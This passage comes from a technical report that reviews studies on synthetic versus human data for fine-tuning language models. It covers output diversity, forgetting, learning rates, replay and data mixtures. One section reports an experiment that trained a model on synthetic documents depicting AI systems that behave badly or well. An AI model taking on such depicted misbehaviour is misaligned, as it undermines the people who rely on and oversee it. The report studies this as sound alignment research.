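| Ordinary SFT loss | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

TOFU brought story diversity back to the base model's level, with a small loss in quality. It also gave the most varied answers on NoveltyBench, a test that compares meaning as well as wording. The training data was the same throughout, so the training method affects diversity even before preference training. Klypa and Cherednichenko didn't test whether the extra diversity survives later reinforcement learning.

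However, the usual training methods all narrow the model when the data supports only one side of a question. Dierking and colleagues trained models to always favour one side in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where the options reflected opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, including on subjects absent from training and in free-form answers. SFT did so within a small fraction of one pass through the data.

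A better loss function can preserve alternative responses that appear in the data or that the model could already produce. It is less likely to help when every training example steers the model away from them.

### Human data against one generator and several

Schaffelder and Gatt's *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* compares human with synthetic data using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions and instructions with answers written by people. The researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from either a single Llama 3.1 model or a mixture of four models of similar size, one of them Llama. They then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on each set and collected the models' answers to about 1,500 new prompts.

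The table shows results for generators about the same size as the student. Higher scores mean more diversity, and the wording scores run from 0 to 100.

| Student and training answers | Wording within an answer | Wording across answers | Meaning across answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 8B, one generator | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| 8B, four generators | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
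| 8B, people | 76.6 | 52.1 | 0.968 |
| 70B, no further training | 78.1 | 58.4 | 0.952 |
| 70B, one generator | 75.8 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 70B, four generators | 77.4 | 58.9 | 0.955 |
| 70B, people | 80.6 | 61.5 | 0.970 |

Human data gave both student models the most varied wording within answers, and data from four generators came closer to that level than data from one. Across answers, human data gave the larger student the most varied wording but the smaller student the least. Differences in diversity of meaning were small and not statistically significant.

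Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how well the student models predicted human answers, using perplexity, where lower is better. The 8B model scored 8.3 before training, 11.0 after training on answers from one generator, 6.9 after training on answers from four, and 4.3 after training on human answers. Perplexity doesn't measure how varied a model's own answers are, however. The human-trained model had also learned the style of the test answers, because they came from the same collection as its training answers.

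These scores don't directly answer the question about response diversity. The researchers compared answers to different prompts, which would differ in meaning even if the model always gave the same answer to a given prompt. This may be why all the semantic scores are close to 0.96. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 79 tokens for the human ones and 243 for the synthetic ones, and longer texts tend to repeat more words. Both student models had already been through post-training, so they had probably lost much of their diversity before the experiment began.

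Comparing one generator with four is also difficult because the single generator was always a Llama model and, in the matched-size runs, was the student itself. Such data may have changed the student little because it was so similar to what the student already produced, regardless of the number of generators. The results suggest that data from several generators can be closer to human writing than data from one, though human answers still do better on most of these measures.

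### When lost diversity matters

Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Suppose a model gets 30% of its attempts right. If it has an independent 30% chance on each attempt at every problem, then at least one of 16 attempts at a problem will be right with probability $1-0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%. If it repeats the same answer on every attempt at a given problem, it will solve only 30% of the problems.

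Real models lie between these extremes. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% compared with 81.2%), but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% compared with 98.2%). Klypa and Cherednichenko found a similar trade-off in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among several from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%. A developer who can check several answers might accept this trade-off, but someone who asks only once would not.

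Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, also benefits from variety. It raised the base Olmo model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, while Think gained less than half a point. Think, already at 93%, had little room to improve, but voting also helped unequally when two models started with similar accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think without reasoning both scored about 49%. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 points for the Think model. Voting can also do harm on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, because the majority answer was often the misconception.

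In creative work, several different answers can all be good, so uniformity is a loss even when each answer improves. The number of effective stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, although a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This helps a reader who wants one story, but not a writer looking for ideas or a magazine receiving a thousand submissions from the same model, who are worse off.

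Losing diversity is a more serious problem on contested questions. On PRISM, which includes conversations about values and controversial subjects, both models lost 78% of their semantic diversity. This figure doesn't show whether any opinions disappeared, since answers can become similar in style and structure while still disagreeing. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, but Instruct's no longer did.

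Dierking and colleagues found that as their models came to favour one side, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. Usually the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training them only to recognise the two views restored much of their ability to take the other side and mostly preserved their default view. A developer can therefore give a model a consistent default opinion without making it unable to represent others, but has to test for both the default and that ability.

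When a question has one correct answer and users need only that answer, less diversity is often an improvement. Most of the diversity loss on HumanEval was of this kind. For example, if a customer asks about the terms of a contract, 16 identical correct answers are better than 15 correct answers and one wrong one.

### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would fine-tune a base model without post-training on different versions of a dataset, all with the same prompts and several answers to each. Different people would write the answers for one version, a single generator for another and several generators for a third. The researchers would match the versions for length, format and correctness. They would add a deliberately narrow human version, with every answer written by one person, and a synthetic version selected to be as varied in meaning as the answers from many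 people.

They would train two models on each version, one with the ordinary SFT loss and one with a loss designed to preserve diversity, then give copies of all the models the same preference training. At each stage they would sample at least 16 answers per new prompt and measure the diversity of all the answers and of the correct ones, using fresh human answers as a reference.

If human authorship matters in itself, the model trained on answers from many people should stay more diverse than the one trained on equally varied synthetic answers. If narrow data is responsible, those two models should be equally diverse, and the model trained on one person's answers should lose as much diversity as the one trained on a single generator's. If the training method sets the limit, all the models should be similarly diverse after preference training, whatever data they started with.

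## Do general capability and transfer fall, and does general data restore them?

A fine-tuned model can give varied answers and still have lost skills it had before. Checking for this takes three separate scores. The first measures performance on the targeted task, using examples the model has not seen. The second measures general capability, using tasks the model could already do. The third measures transfer to new data or tasks related to the target, such as notes from a different hospital for a model trained on one hospital's patient notes.

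Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can improve a model's score on the target task while lowering its general capability. In one example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. Across the models in that study, SFT lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

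### How forgetting happens

In fine-tuning, forgetting means that the model loses abilities it had before. The SFT loss is computed only on the new examples, so an update that lowers it may raise the loss on other text.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. The old task needs $u$ to stay at 0 and doesn't use $v$. The new task needs the two to add up to 2:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u+v-2)^2$$

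Training on the new task alone moves both parameters by the same amount, so they end at 1. The new loss is then 0, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 0.5. Setting $u=0$ and $v=2$ would have solved both tasks.

Mixing in some of the old task's data gives that task a weight of $p$, so the total loss becomes $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + pL_{\text{old}}$. For any $p$ above zero, this loss is lowest at $u=0$ and $v=2$. With only 1% old data, the model still eventually reaches this minimum, but it first moves close to $u=v=1$ and then moves slowly to the minimum.

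The result is very different if the tasks conflict. If the new task needed $u$ itself to equal 2, the best compromise with 1% old data would be $u=1.98$, which is almost complete forgetting. A little old data should therefore help a lot when the model has several ways to learn the new task, and much less when it has only one.

### Losses after supervised fine-tuning

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, fine-tuned base models and their instruction-tuned versions on three synthetic datasets. One was Alpaca, with 52,000 examples. The others had 4,000 examples each, written to require several skills at once. Instruct-SkillMix pairs skills at random, while the researchers' own method, STEPS, arranges skills in a hierarchy and picks combinations that are unusual but still make sense together. These are the scores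 on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 6.94 | 3.44 | 6.63 |
| Alpaca | 4.13 | 5.04 | 3.79 | 4.03 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 4.55 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 5.95 |
| STEPS | 4.66 | 7.35 | 5.85 | 6.23 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca doubled the MT-Bench score of Llama's base model and lowered the Instruct model's score by almost two points, which left the two within a point of each other. This is roughly what you would expect, because SFT makes a model's answers more like those in its training data, whether those are better or worse than its own. MT-Bench tests the general instruction following that Alpaca was supposed to teach, so the Instruct model got worse at the targeted task.

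Wei and colleagues suggest that many single-skill examples made the model forget how to combine skills. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Alpaca also has 13 times as many examples as the other sets, and its answers came from a 2022 OpenAI model. Since 4,000 synthetic examples from STEPS improved the same Llama model, the comparison isn't evidence against synthetic data in general.

STEPS also lowered some scores. Mistral Instruct lost 0.4 points on MT-Bench. On WildBench, a test of more complex requests, Llama Instruct's score for creative tasks fell from 43.0 to 25.2, even though its overall score rose from 34.2 to 36.3 and its score for seeking information rose from 37.9 to 46.1.

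Fine-tuning can lower scores most in subjects close to the targeted task. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after SFT on LIMO, a small set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. Scores fell by 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and 5.4% in chemistry, but by only 0.9% in mathematics, 0.3% in history and 0.1% in business. Engineering, chemistry and physics also had the largest losses with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The reason may be that they rely on the multi-step working that the training changed.

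### How much the learning rate matters

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from setting it too high. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a dataset of about 10,000 examples in which the model reads a patient note and calculates a value such as a risk score. They used the dataset's own worked solutions as training answers. They measured general capability as the average score on three tests, which covered instruction following, mathematics and programming.

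| Learning rate | MedCalc accuracy | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the score on the targeted task by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general capability. Both runs used the same data, so a developer who saw only the run with the higher learning rate might wrongly blame the data for the loss in general capability.

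Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If fine-tuning improves the model's loss on the target data by a fixed amount $\Delta$, the rise in its loss on general data is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone. This fits the experiments, in which a low learning rate greatly reduced forgetting but didn't always eliminate it.

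The largest step that keeps forgetting within a fixed tolerance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per example to which the model gives a low probability. Four times as many such tokens would halve that step. In a test on classifying shopping results, models trained on bare labels, which contain few unlikely tokens, did about as well at the higher learning rate as at the lower one.

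This could give synthetic data an advantage besides price. Ren and colleagues' experiments suggested that the student model often assigns higher probability to model-written answers than to human ones. Model-written answers should therefore contain fewer unlikely tokens and cause less forgetting at the same learning rate. Lin and colleagues did not compare human with synthetic answers, so this remains a prediction.

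A low learning rate can reduce the gain on the target task more than it did on MedCalc. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives results for Qwen3 4B after fine-tuning on Galician, a language of north-western Spain. The target score is how often the fine-tuned model beat or tied with the original, adjusted so that the original scores 50%. The other columns show changes in percentage points, and the average also includes two common-sense reasoning tests.

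| Method | Target score | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 89.0% | −25.1 | −10.4 | −14.3 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 77.5% | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −45.6 | −2.1 | −13.4 |
| FINCH | 90.0% | 0.0 | −5.1 | −2.4 |

The low learning rate prevented nearly all the forgetting but lost 11.5 points on the target task. FINCH, which adapts the learning rate to the loss during training, kept the target gain with much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. However, it lost five points on MMLU, so developers still have to decide which abilities matter to them.

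Although LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed, in this experiment it damaged instruction following more than any other method in the table, while nearly preserving the MMLU score. Lin and colleagues similarly found that a higher learning rate did less visible damage on multiple-choice tests than on mathematics and programming. They suggest that choosing an option is easier than writing a long answer, in which a model has many more chances to make a mistake. A developer who tests retention only with multiple-choice questions will probably underestimate the loss.

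### Learning from fictional facts

Fine-tuning on a narrow, artificial task can also improve performance on related tasks, depending on the training objective. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on questions about invented worlds. In PhantomWiki, one of their four datasets, the model receives articles about 25 fictional people and a question such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" It has to find the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the nephew.

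The researchers call this data synthetic, but a program generates the questions from templates, so they are not what this report means by synthetic data, which is text written by a model. The model writes its own attempts at the questions and receives a reward based on how well its final answer matches the correct one.

All the models improved on five benchmarks, most based on Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata, that require combining facts from several passages. Training on 10,000 PhantomWiki questions raised the smallest model's scores by 56% to 131%, though the fictional facts in those questions could not have helped it answer the benchmark questions. The models also did better on new fictional worlds and on questions with more steps than those in training, and their reasoning contained more correct intermediate answers. They seem to have learned to chain facts together, not just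 to use the expected answer format.

SFT on worked solutions to the fictional questions improved performance on that kind of question but did not transfer to the real benchmarks. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same subject matter, so the difference in transfer seems to come from the training objective. Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it strengthens successful attempts in the model's own words, whereas SFT trains the model to copy a template's wording and fixed structure. An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain the result, because Kabra and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

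Their experiment is good evidence that artificial data can teach a transferable skill. But reinforcement learning on real questions from the benchmarks' own domains still did better, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial data is as good as real data for this purpose. We also can't tell from improvement on related questions whether unrelated abilities survived.

In Ashok and May's out-of-distribution test, accuracy instead fell as synthetic examples replaced human ones. But they used SFT and replaced good human data, while Kabra and colleagues compared each model with itself before the extra training. Both results can be true, because training on synthetic data can lead to better transfer than no further training but worse transfer than training on human data.

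### When more training follows

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a 2026 experiment in which a large amount of narrow synthetic data did no lasting harm to general capability. The researchers started with a pre-trained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on the same number of documents describing AI systems that behave badly. They mixed no other data into either set. A third copy did not receive this training.

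All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. Afterwards they did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on programming problems from the contest site CodeForces.

The synthetic documents might still have weakened general capability temporarily. The researchers report capability scores only after the later training, which covered the same kinds of skills as the tests and might have restored any that were lost. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model and releases it immediately has no later training to restore lost skills.

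Later training may remove a narrow dataset's benefits as well as its side effects, so developers have to check whether the benefits survive. The documents changed the models' choices on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, but on conversations and agent tasks, the copy trained on good behaviour was not consistently better behaved than the copy trained on bad behaviour. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected these tests more than the documents did.

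### What 1% of web text preserves

Replay can also limit forgetting when a developer can't rely on later training. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay a model needs. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of mostly natural text, including scientific papers, legal documents and emails. The fine-tuning sets contained 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and replayed web text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture.

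They measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on web text, at the point in fine-tuning where the loss on held-out target text was lowest. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the web-text loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of replayed text. The other letters are positive constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. More fine-tuning data causes more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Larger models forget less. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For scientific papers, where $B$ is 544, replaying a 1% share is equivalent to multiplying $N$ by 6.4.

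The fitted constants give these rises in web-text loss for the smallest model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens:

| Fine-tuning text | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most with the mathematics exercises, which look least like ordinary web text. Without replay, the largest model's rise on those exercises would be only 0.20.

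About 0.05 or 0.06 of each figure is the constant $E$, which remains even if the model trains only on web text. Pre-training ended with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit. Apart from this constant, the share of forgetting that 1% replay removes ranges from about half for Wikipedia to 96% for the mathematics exercises. Bethune and colleagues say that 1% "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set", which is somewhat overstated for some of these domains. The result is still impressive for so little text. In one of their runs, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens, and it barely changed the loss on the target text.

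### Replay can also improve the targeted task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve both general capability and performance on the target task, even though it takes up part of the training. They pre-trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instruction-following examples. In some runs they mixed fresh web text into the fine-tuning stage and shortened pre-training to match, so that every model trained on 4 billion tokens in total.

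The best replay share multiplied target-data efficiency by 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (The paper's opening figure instead gives 1.87 for mathematics.) A factor of 1.87 means that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 7.5 million target tokens to reach the loss that replay reached with 4 million. Replay also reduced the rise in loss on web text.

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay might help. Loss jumps sharply in the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce the jump by making the change of data less abrupt. Replay may also stop the model from overfitting to a small target set. It helped most when the target material was absent from pre-training, and no longer helped when they moved three-quarters of the target data into pre-training.

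They then tested the idea on full-sized models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of website navigation, reached 32.9% accuracy without replay. Mixing in general conversations from OpenHermes or UltraChat raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. The scores come from comparing the model's actions with recorded ones, so they don't measure how often it would finish a task on a live website. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying web text improved its accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%.

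OpenHermes and UltraChat are both largely synthetic. In the web-navigation experiment, broad data generated by models improved the result of training on narrow data from people. This suggests that general data doesn't have to be human-written to be useful. It is also consistent with breadth mattering more than who wrote the data, although the experiment didn't include a comparison between synthetic and human conversations.

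Replay requires more computation if the developer keeps all the target data. If replay makes up a share $\rho$ of training steps, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as long. A 10% share adds about 11% to the training time, and a 50% share doubles it.

### When web text is the wrong thing to replay

Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, tested replay with program-generated data. Their targeted task was bAbI, a collection of short puzzles such as working out where Mary is after she moves between rooms. They continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, on 10 million to 1 billion tokens, of which 5% to 25% were educational web text.

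Replaying 5% to 10% web text gave the best balance between general capability and puzzle performance. More web text added no meaningful protection on eight general benchmarks and left less room for the puzzles. Puzzle scores stopped improving at about 316 million tokens. For the same number of tokens, training on many different puzzles worked much better than repeating the original 1,000 examples per task. The researchers made the larger set with the original rule-based generator, adding more names, objects and places.

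The finding that 5% to 10% replay is enough depends on leaving out GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Spiegelhalter and colleagues included it at first but removed it from the main analysis because the web text didn't protect the model's score. Keeping the original score would have taken more than 80% replay. In one problem, the original model correctly calculated that 4 tables with 4 legs each and 2 screws per leg need 32 screws. After training with 40% replay, the model did not multiply by the 2 screws per leg. The researchers checked for errors in how their software read the answers and found none, so the model had become worse at mathematics.

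They suspected that the web text contained too little mathematics, so they gave 15% of the replay budget to AugGSM8K, a set of variations on GSM8K problems. The GSM8K score then rose well above its starting point. At a total replay share of 5%, these problems would make up 0.75% of the training tokens. But the problems closely resemble the test, so the improvement partly reflects new learning and doesn't show that such a small amount would preserve mathematical ability in general.

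### Why loss on web text is not enough

Bethune and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether 1% replay preserves the ability to follow instructions, use tools or hold conversations, because their models had never learned to do these things. Low loss on web text doesn't imply these abilities either, since base models often predict web text well but don't reliably do what a user asks.

Average loss can also hide serious damage. Suppose an ability depends on one token in a thousand, and fine-tuning lowers the model's probability for those tokens from 0.9 to 0.1. Their loss rises by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, but the average over all the text rises by only 0.0022, far less than the rise of about 0.05 in Bethune and colleagues' models even when they trained on web text alone. If the ability never appears in web text, the average loss on web text doesn't change at all.

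Tool use is a good example, because web pages contain few of the structured calls a model has to write. When Gemini 3 Flash became worse at using tools, Google DeepMind got good results by mixing in the model's ordinary SFT data, which resembles the model's actual use much more closely than web pages do. A developer who wants to keep an ability should therefore replay examples of it and test it directly, with prompts that require the model to write full answers or carry out the task.

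Response diversity also needs its own test, because a model can remain good at continuing many kinds of web pages while giving nearly the same reply each time a user asks for a story.

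## Does a mixture beat either source alone?

Two of the studies described so far seem to give opposite advice. Ashok and May found that 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved models trained on otherwise synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures almost never beat the better single source, and advise developers to use only one.

### The mixed-budget runs

Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on each mixture, 95% to 99% of it on human data. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random samples, and averaged the results. On summarisation, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with every mixture, compared with 0.72 for its best synthetic run and 0.59 for its best human run. Across the other models and the helpfulness task, nearly all the mixtures fell below the better source and several fell below both. Qwen came closest to an exception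 on helpfulness. With two of the mixtures, the better of its two runs slightly exceeded the best human result, but the average of the two did not.

These splits sound almost entirely human, but human examples cost so much more that most of the mixtures were mainly synthetic by count. A 99/1 split of the helpfulness budget buys $12,870 / 1.30 = 9,900$ human examples and $130 / 0.0102 \approx 12,700$ synthetic ones. The same calculation for other splits gives:

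| Dollars, human/synthetic | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic share | Synthetic, summarisation | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 12,700 | 56% | 6,700 | 40% |
| 98/2 | 9,800 | 25,500 | 72% | 13,400 | 58% |
| 96/4 | 9,600 | 51,000 | 84% | 26,800 | 74% |
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 63,700 | 87% | 33,500 | 78% |

HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens, while the synthetic helpfulness examples average 180. If HelpSteer3 supplied the human part of the helpfulness mixtures, those mixtures were only about 18% to 53% synthetic when measured in tokens.

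Every mixture contained at least 9,500 human examples, so none had a human addition as small as Ashok and May's. At Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices, a set with 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples would cost about $212, 77% of it for the human examples. Spending $13,000 on a set with the same proportions would require nearly 300,000 synthetic examples, almost three times as many as the researchers had. They suggest that future work test small, targeted human additions.

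### Different baselines

Ashok and May compared each mixture with a synthetic set of the same size. Banerjee and colleagues compared each mixture with the best run from either source at any budget, which is a much harder test. Ashok and May's mixtures mostly fail this test, since on almost all their datasets, models trained on 90% synthetic data did slightly worse than models trained on human data alone. Adding a few human examples can therefore improve a synthetic set a lot and still leave it worse than a fully human one.

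This explains much but not all of the disagreement, as you can see by applying Ashok and May's baseline to the summarisation results. The 99/1 mixture had about 16,600 examples. The same number of synthetic examples would cost about $320, close to the $300 budget that Banerjee and colleagues tested. Synthetic data had produced most of its gains by that budget, so Llama would presumably have scored not far below 0.72. Replacing 9,900 of those examples with human ones seems to have made the model considerably worse.

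The effect of adding human examples depends on how good they are for the task. Ashok and May's human examples were better than their synthetic ones, at least on their tests. But the human summaries from TL;DR were apparently worse, per example, than the synthetic summaries.

### Examples or dollars

Ashok and May's main experiment leaves out price, but their estimates of what a human example is worth allow a rough conversion to dollars. At Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices, 200 human examples cost $260, and the same money buys about 25,500 synthetic ones. The table compares that number with the extra synthetic examples needed to match the 200 human ones:

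| Dataset | Median estimate | Cheaper option at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | Synthetic |
| ROPES | 6,006 | Synthetic |
| WANLI | 16,905 | Synthetic |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | Human |

A developer with a fixed budget would therefore buy more synthetic data for three of the four datasets, even though a human example is worth more than a synthetic one on all four. The prices come from preference data, so they're only a rough guide here. Ashok and May's synthetic examples were probably even cheaper, because they didn't pay for 32 judge votes on each one. The FairytaleQA estimate is especially uncertain, and it's possible that no amount of synthetic data would match the human examples there.

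### Checkable answers and judged preferences

The two studies also score answers differently. Fact verification and question answering have short reference answers, and the human training examples follow the test's conventions, which a model can learn from 125 examples. Helpfulness has no single correct answer, and the judge gives no credit for writing like a particular dataset.

That may be why adding so few human examples helped in one study, but nobody has confirmed it. Ashok and May compared the errors of models trained on purely human and purely synthetic data and found no general pattern. They also cite earlier work in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective classification tasks. If that holds generally, human data should matter more for helpfulness than for fact verification, which is not what the two studies suggest.

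Suppose good answers to a question are half prose and half lists. People write prose 90% of the time, and the generator writes it 20% of the time. A model that matches training data with a prose share of $a$ has an average loss on the good answers of

$$-0.5\log a - 0.5\log(1-a)$$

The loss is 1.20 with human data, 0.92 with synthetic data, and 0.69 with a mixture that is 57% synthetic, where $a$ is 0.5. The mixture has the lowest loss because the two sources err in opposite directions. If the test answers instead come from the same people as the human training data, the target is 90% prose. Human data alone then gives the lowest loss, and adding any synthetic data raises it, although adding a little human data to a synthetic set still lowers it. Ashok and May's experiment is closer to the second case.

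Win rates work differently from loss. Suppose a model trained on a mixture answers in the style of the synthetic data for a fraction $\lambda$ of the prompts and in the style of the human data for the rest. If each style keeps its usual win rate, Llama's on summarisation would be

$$0.72\lambda + 0.59(1-\lambda)$$

which always lies between the two sources. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, and dilution of this kind would give a score between 0.59 and 0.72. It can't explain scores of 0.52 to 0.56.

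Answer length may help explain the low scores. On summarisation, answers averaged 37 tokens after mixed training, compared with 92 after training on synthetic data alone and 213 after training on human data alone. Summaries this short could easily omit something the judge considered essential, though the researchers did not test whether length caused the low scores.

Mixing may work better when the two sources are similar. Zhu and colleagues found that adding synthetic examples to a small human set helped on question answering, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their human and synthetic data was about 0.01, and hurt on story completion, where it was between 2.5 and 3.0. Two tasks are too few to set a threshold, but the comparison fits the other studies. Ashok and May's generator was given human examples from the same dataset and worked from the same human-written passages. Banerjee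 and colleagues modelled their synthetic helpfulness data on HH, whose conversations are much shorter than HelpSteer3's.

### Mixtures in pre-training

The evidence for mixtures is much stronger in pre-training, where the natural data is web text. The synthetic shares below are fractions of tokens.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic. The synthetic part was either rephrased web text or newly written textbook material. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and the textbook material alone was clearly worse. Mixing web text with either kind worked much better than using that kind alone. Given plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same validation loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

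The best share of synthetic text depended on its type. For rephrased text, 33% and 67% gave similar results. For textbooks, 33% beat web text alone once training passed about 20 billion tokens, while 67% did worse than web text. To look for a reason, the researchers examined the datasets' vocabulary. No single training set covered all the words common in the test texts, so combining sources could fill gaps in each, as in the prose-and-lists example. However, web text did not give the lowest loss even though it had the widest coverage and was closest to the test texts, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

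*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares mixtures directly with each source alone. The researchers rewrote educational web pages in four formats and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Training on only the web text used in the mixtures gave an average score of 11.82 across 12 benchmarks.

| Synthetic format | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
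|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat both of their sources, though the advantage for mathematics problems was tiny. In a separate test with a better generator, the average score rose from 15.1 at a 10% synthetic share to 16.8 at 60% and stayed almost level up to 90%. This optimum is much higher than the roughly 30% reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. One likely reason is that the earlier study measured loss on ordinary text, while this one used benchmarks, some of which resemble the synthetic formats.

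The synthetic formats scored lower than DCLM, a strong web dataset, on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. On HellaSwag, the table format scored 6.05 alone and 7.38 in the mixture, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. The researchers attribute the gap to the loss of varied, unstructured language in synthetic text. But the educational web text in the mixture scored only 7.51 alone, so much of the gap between the mixture and DCLM probably comes from the choice of web text. When the researchers mixed tutorials with DCLM instead, the HellaSwag score was 8.87.

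They also combined the tutorials with Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written educational texts, without any ordinary web text. This mixture scored 12.99, compared with 12.32 for the tutorials alone and 10.33 for Cosmopedia alone. Two synthetic sources can therefore complement each other, although mixing the tutorials with good web text helped about three times as much.

The quality of the web text matters in other studies too. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), rewritten text alone did worse than the best web text at all three scales tested, but adding it to good web text raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.3 points. *DataOrchestra* (2026) reports that mixing was reliable when researchers selected the best web text and much less reliable when they chose web text at random. The study's most successful method works passage by passage, leaving good web text as it is and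 rewriting the rest. Even without further mixing, it beat every mixture made with the two older rewriting methods.

A shortage of good web text also makes mixing more attractive. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) argues that real text is worth repeating because of its quality, but each repetition teaches less, so synthetic documents eventually add more than another repetition would. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. The larger model wasn't tested above 25%, so its optimum could be higher. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* instead found larger models less tolerant of a high synthetic share, so model size alone doesn't determine the right mixture.

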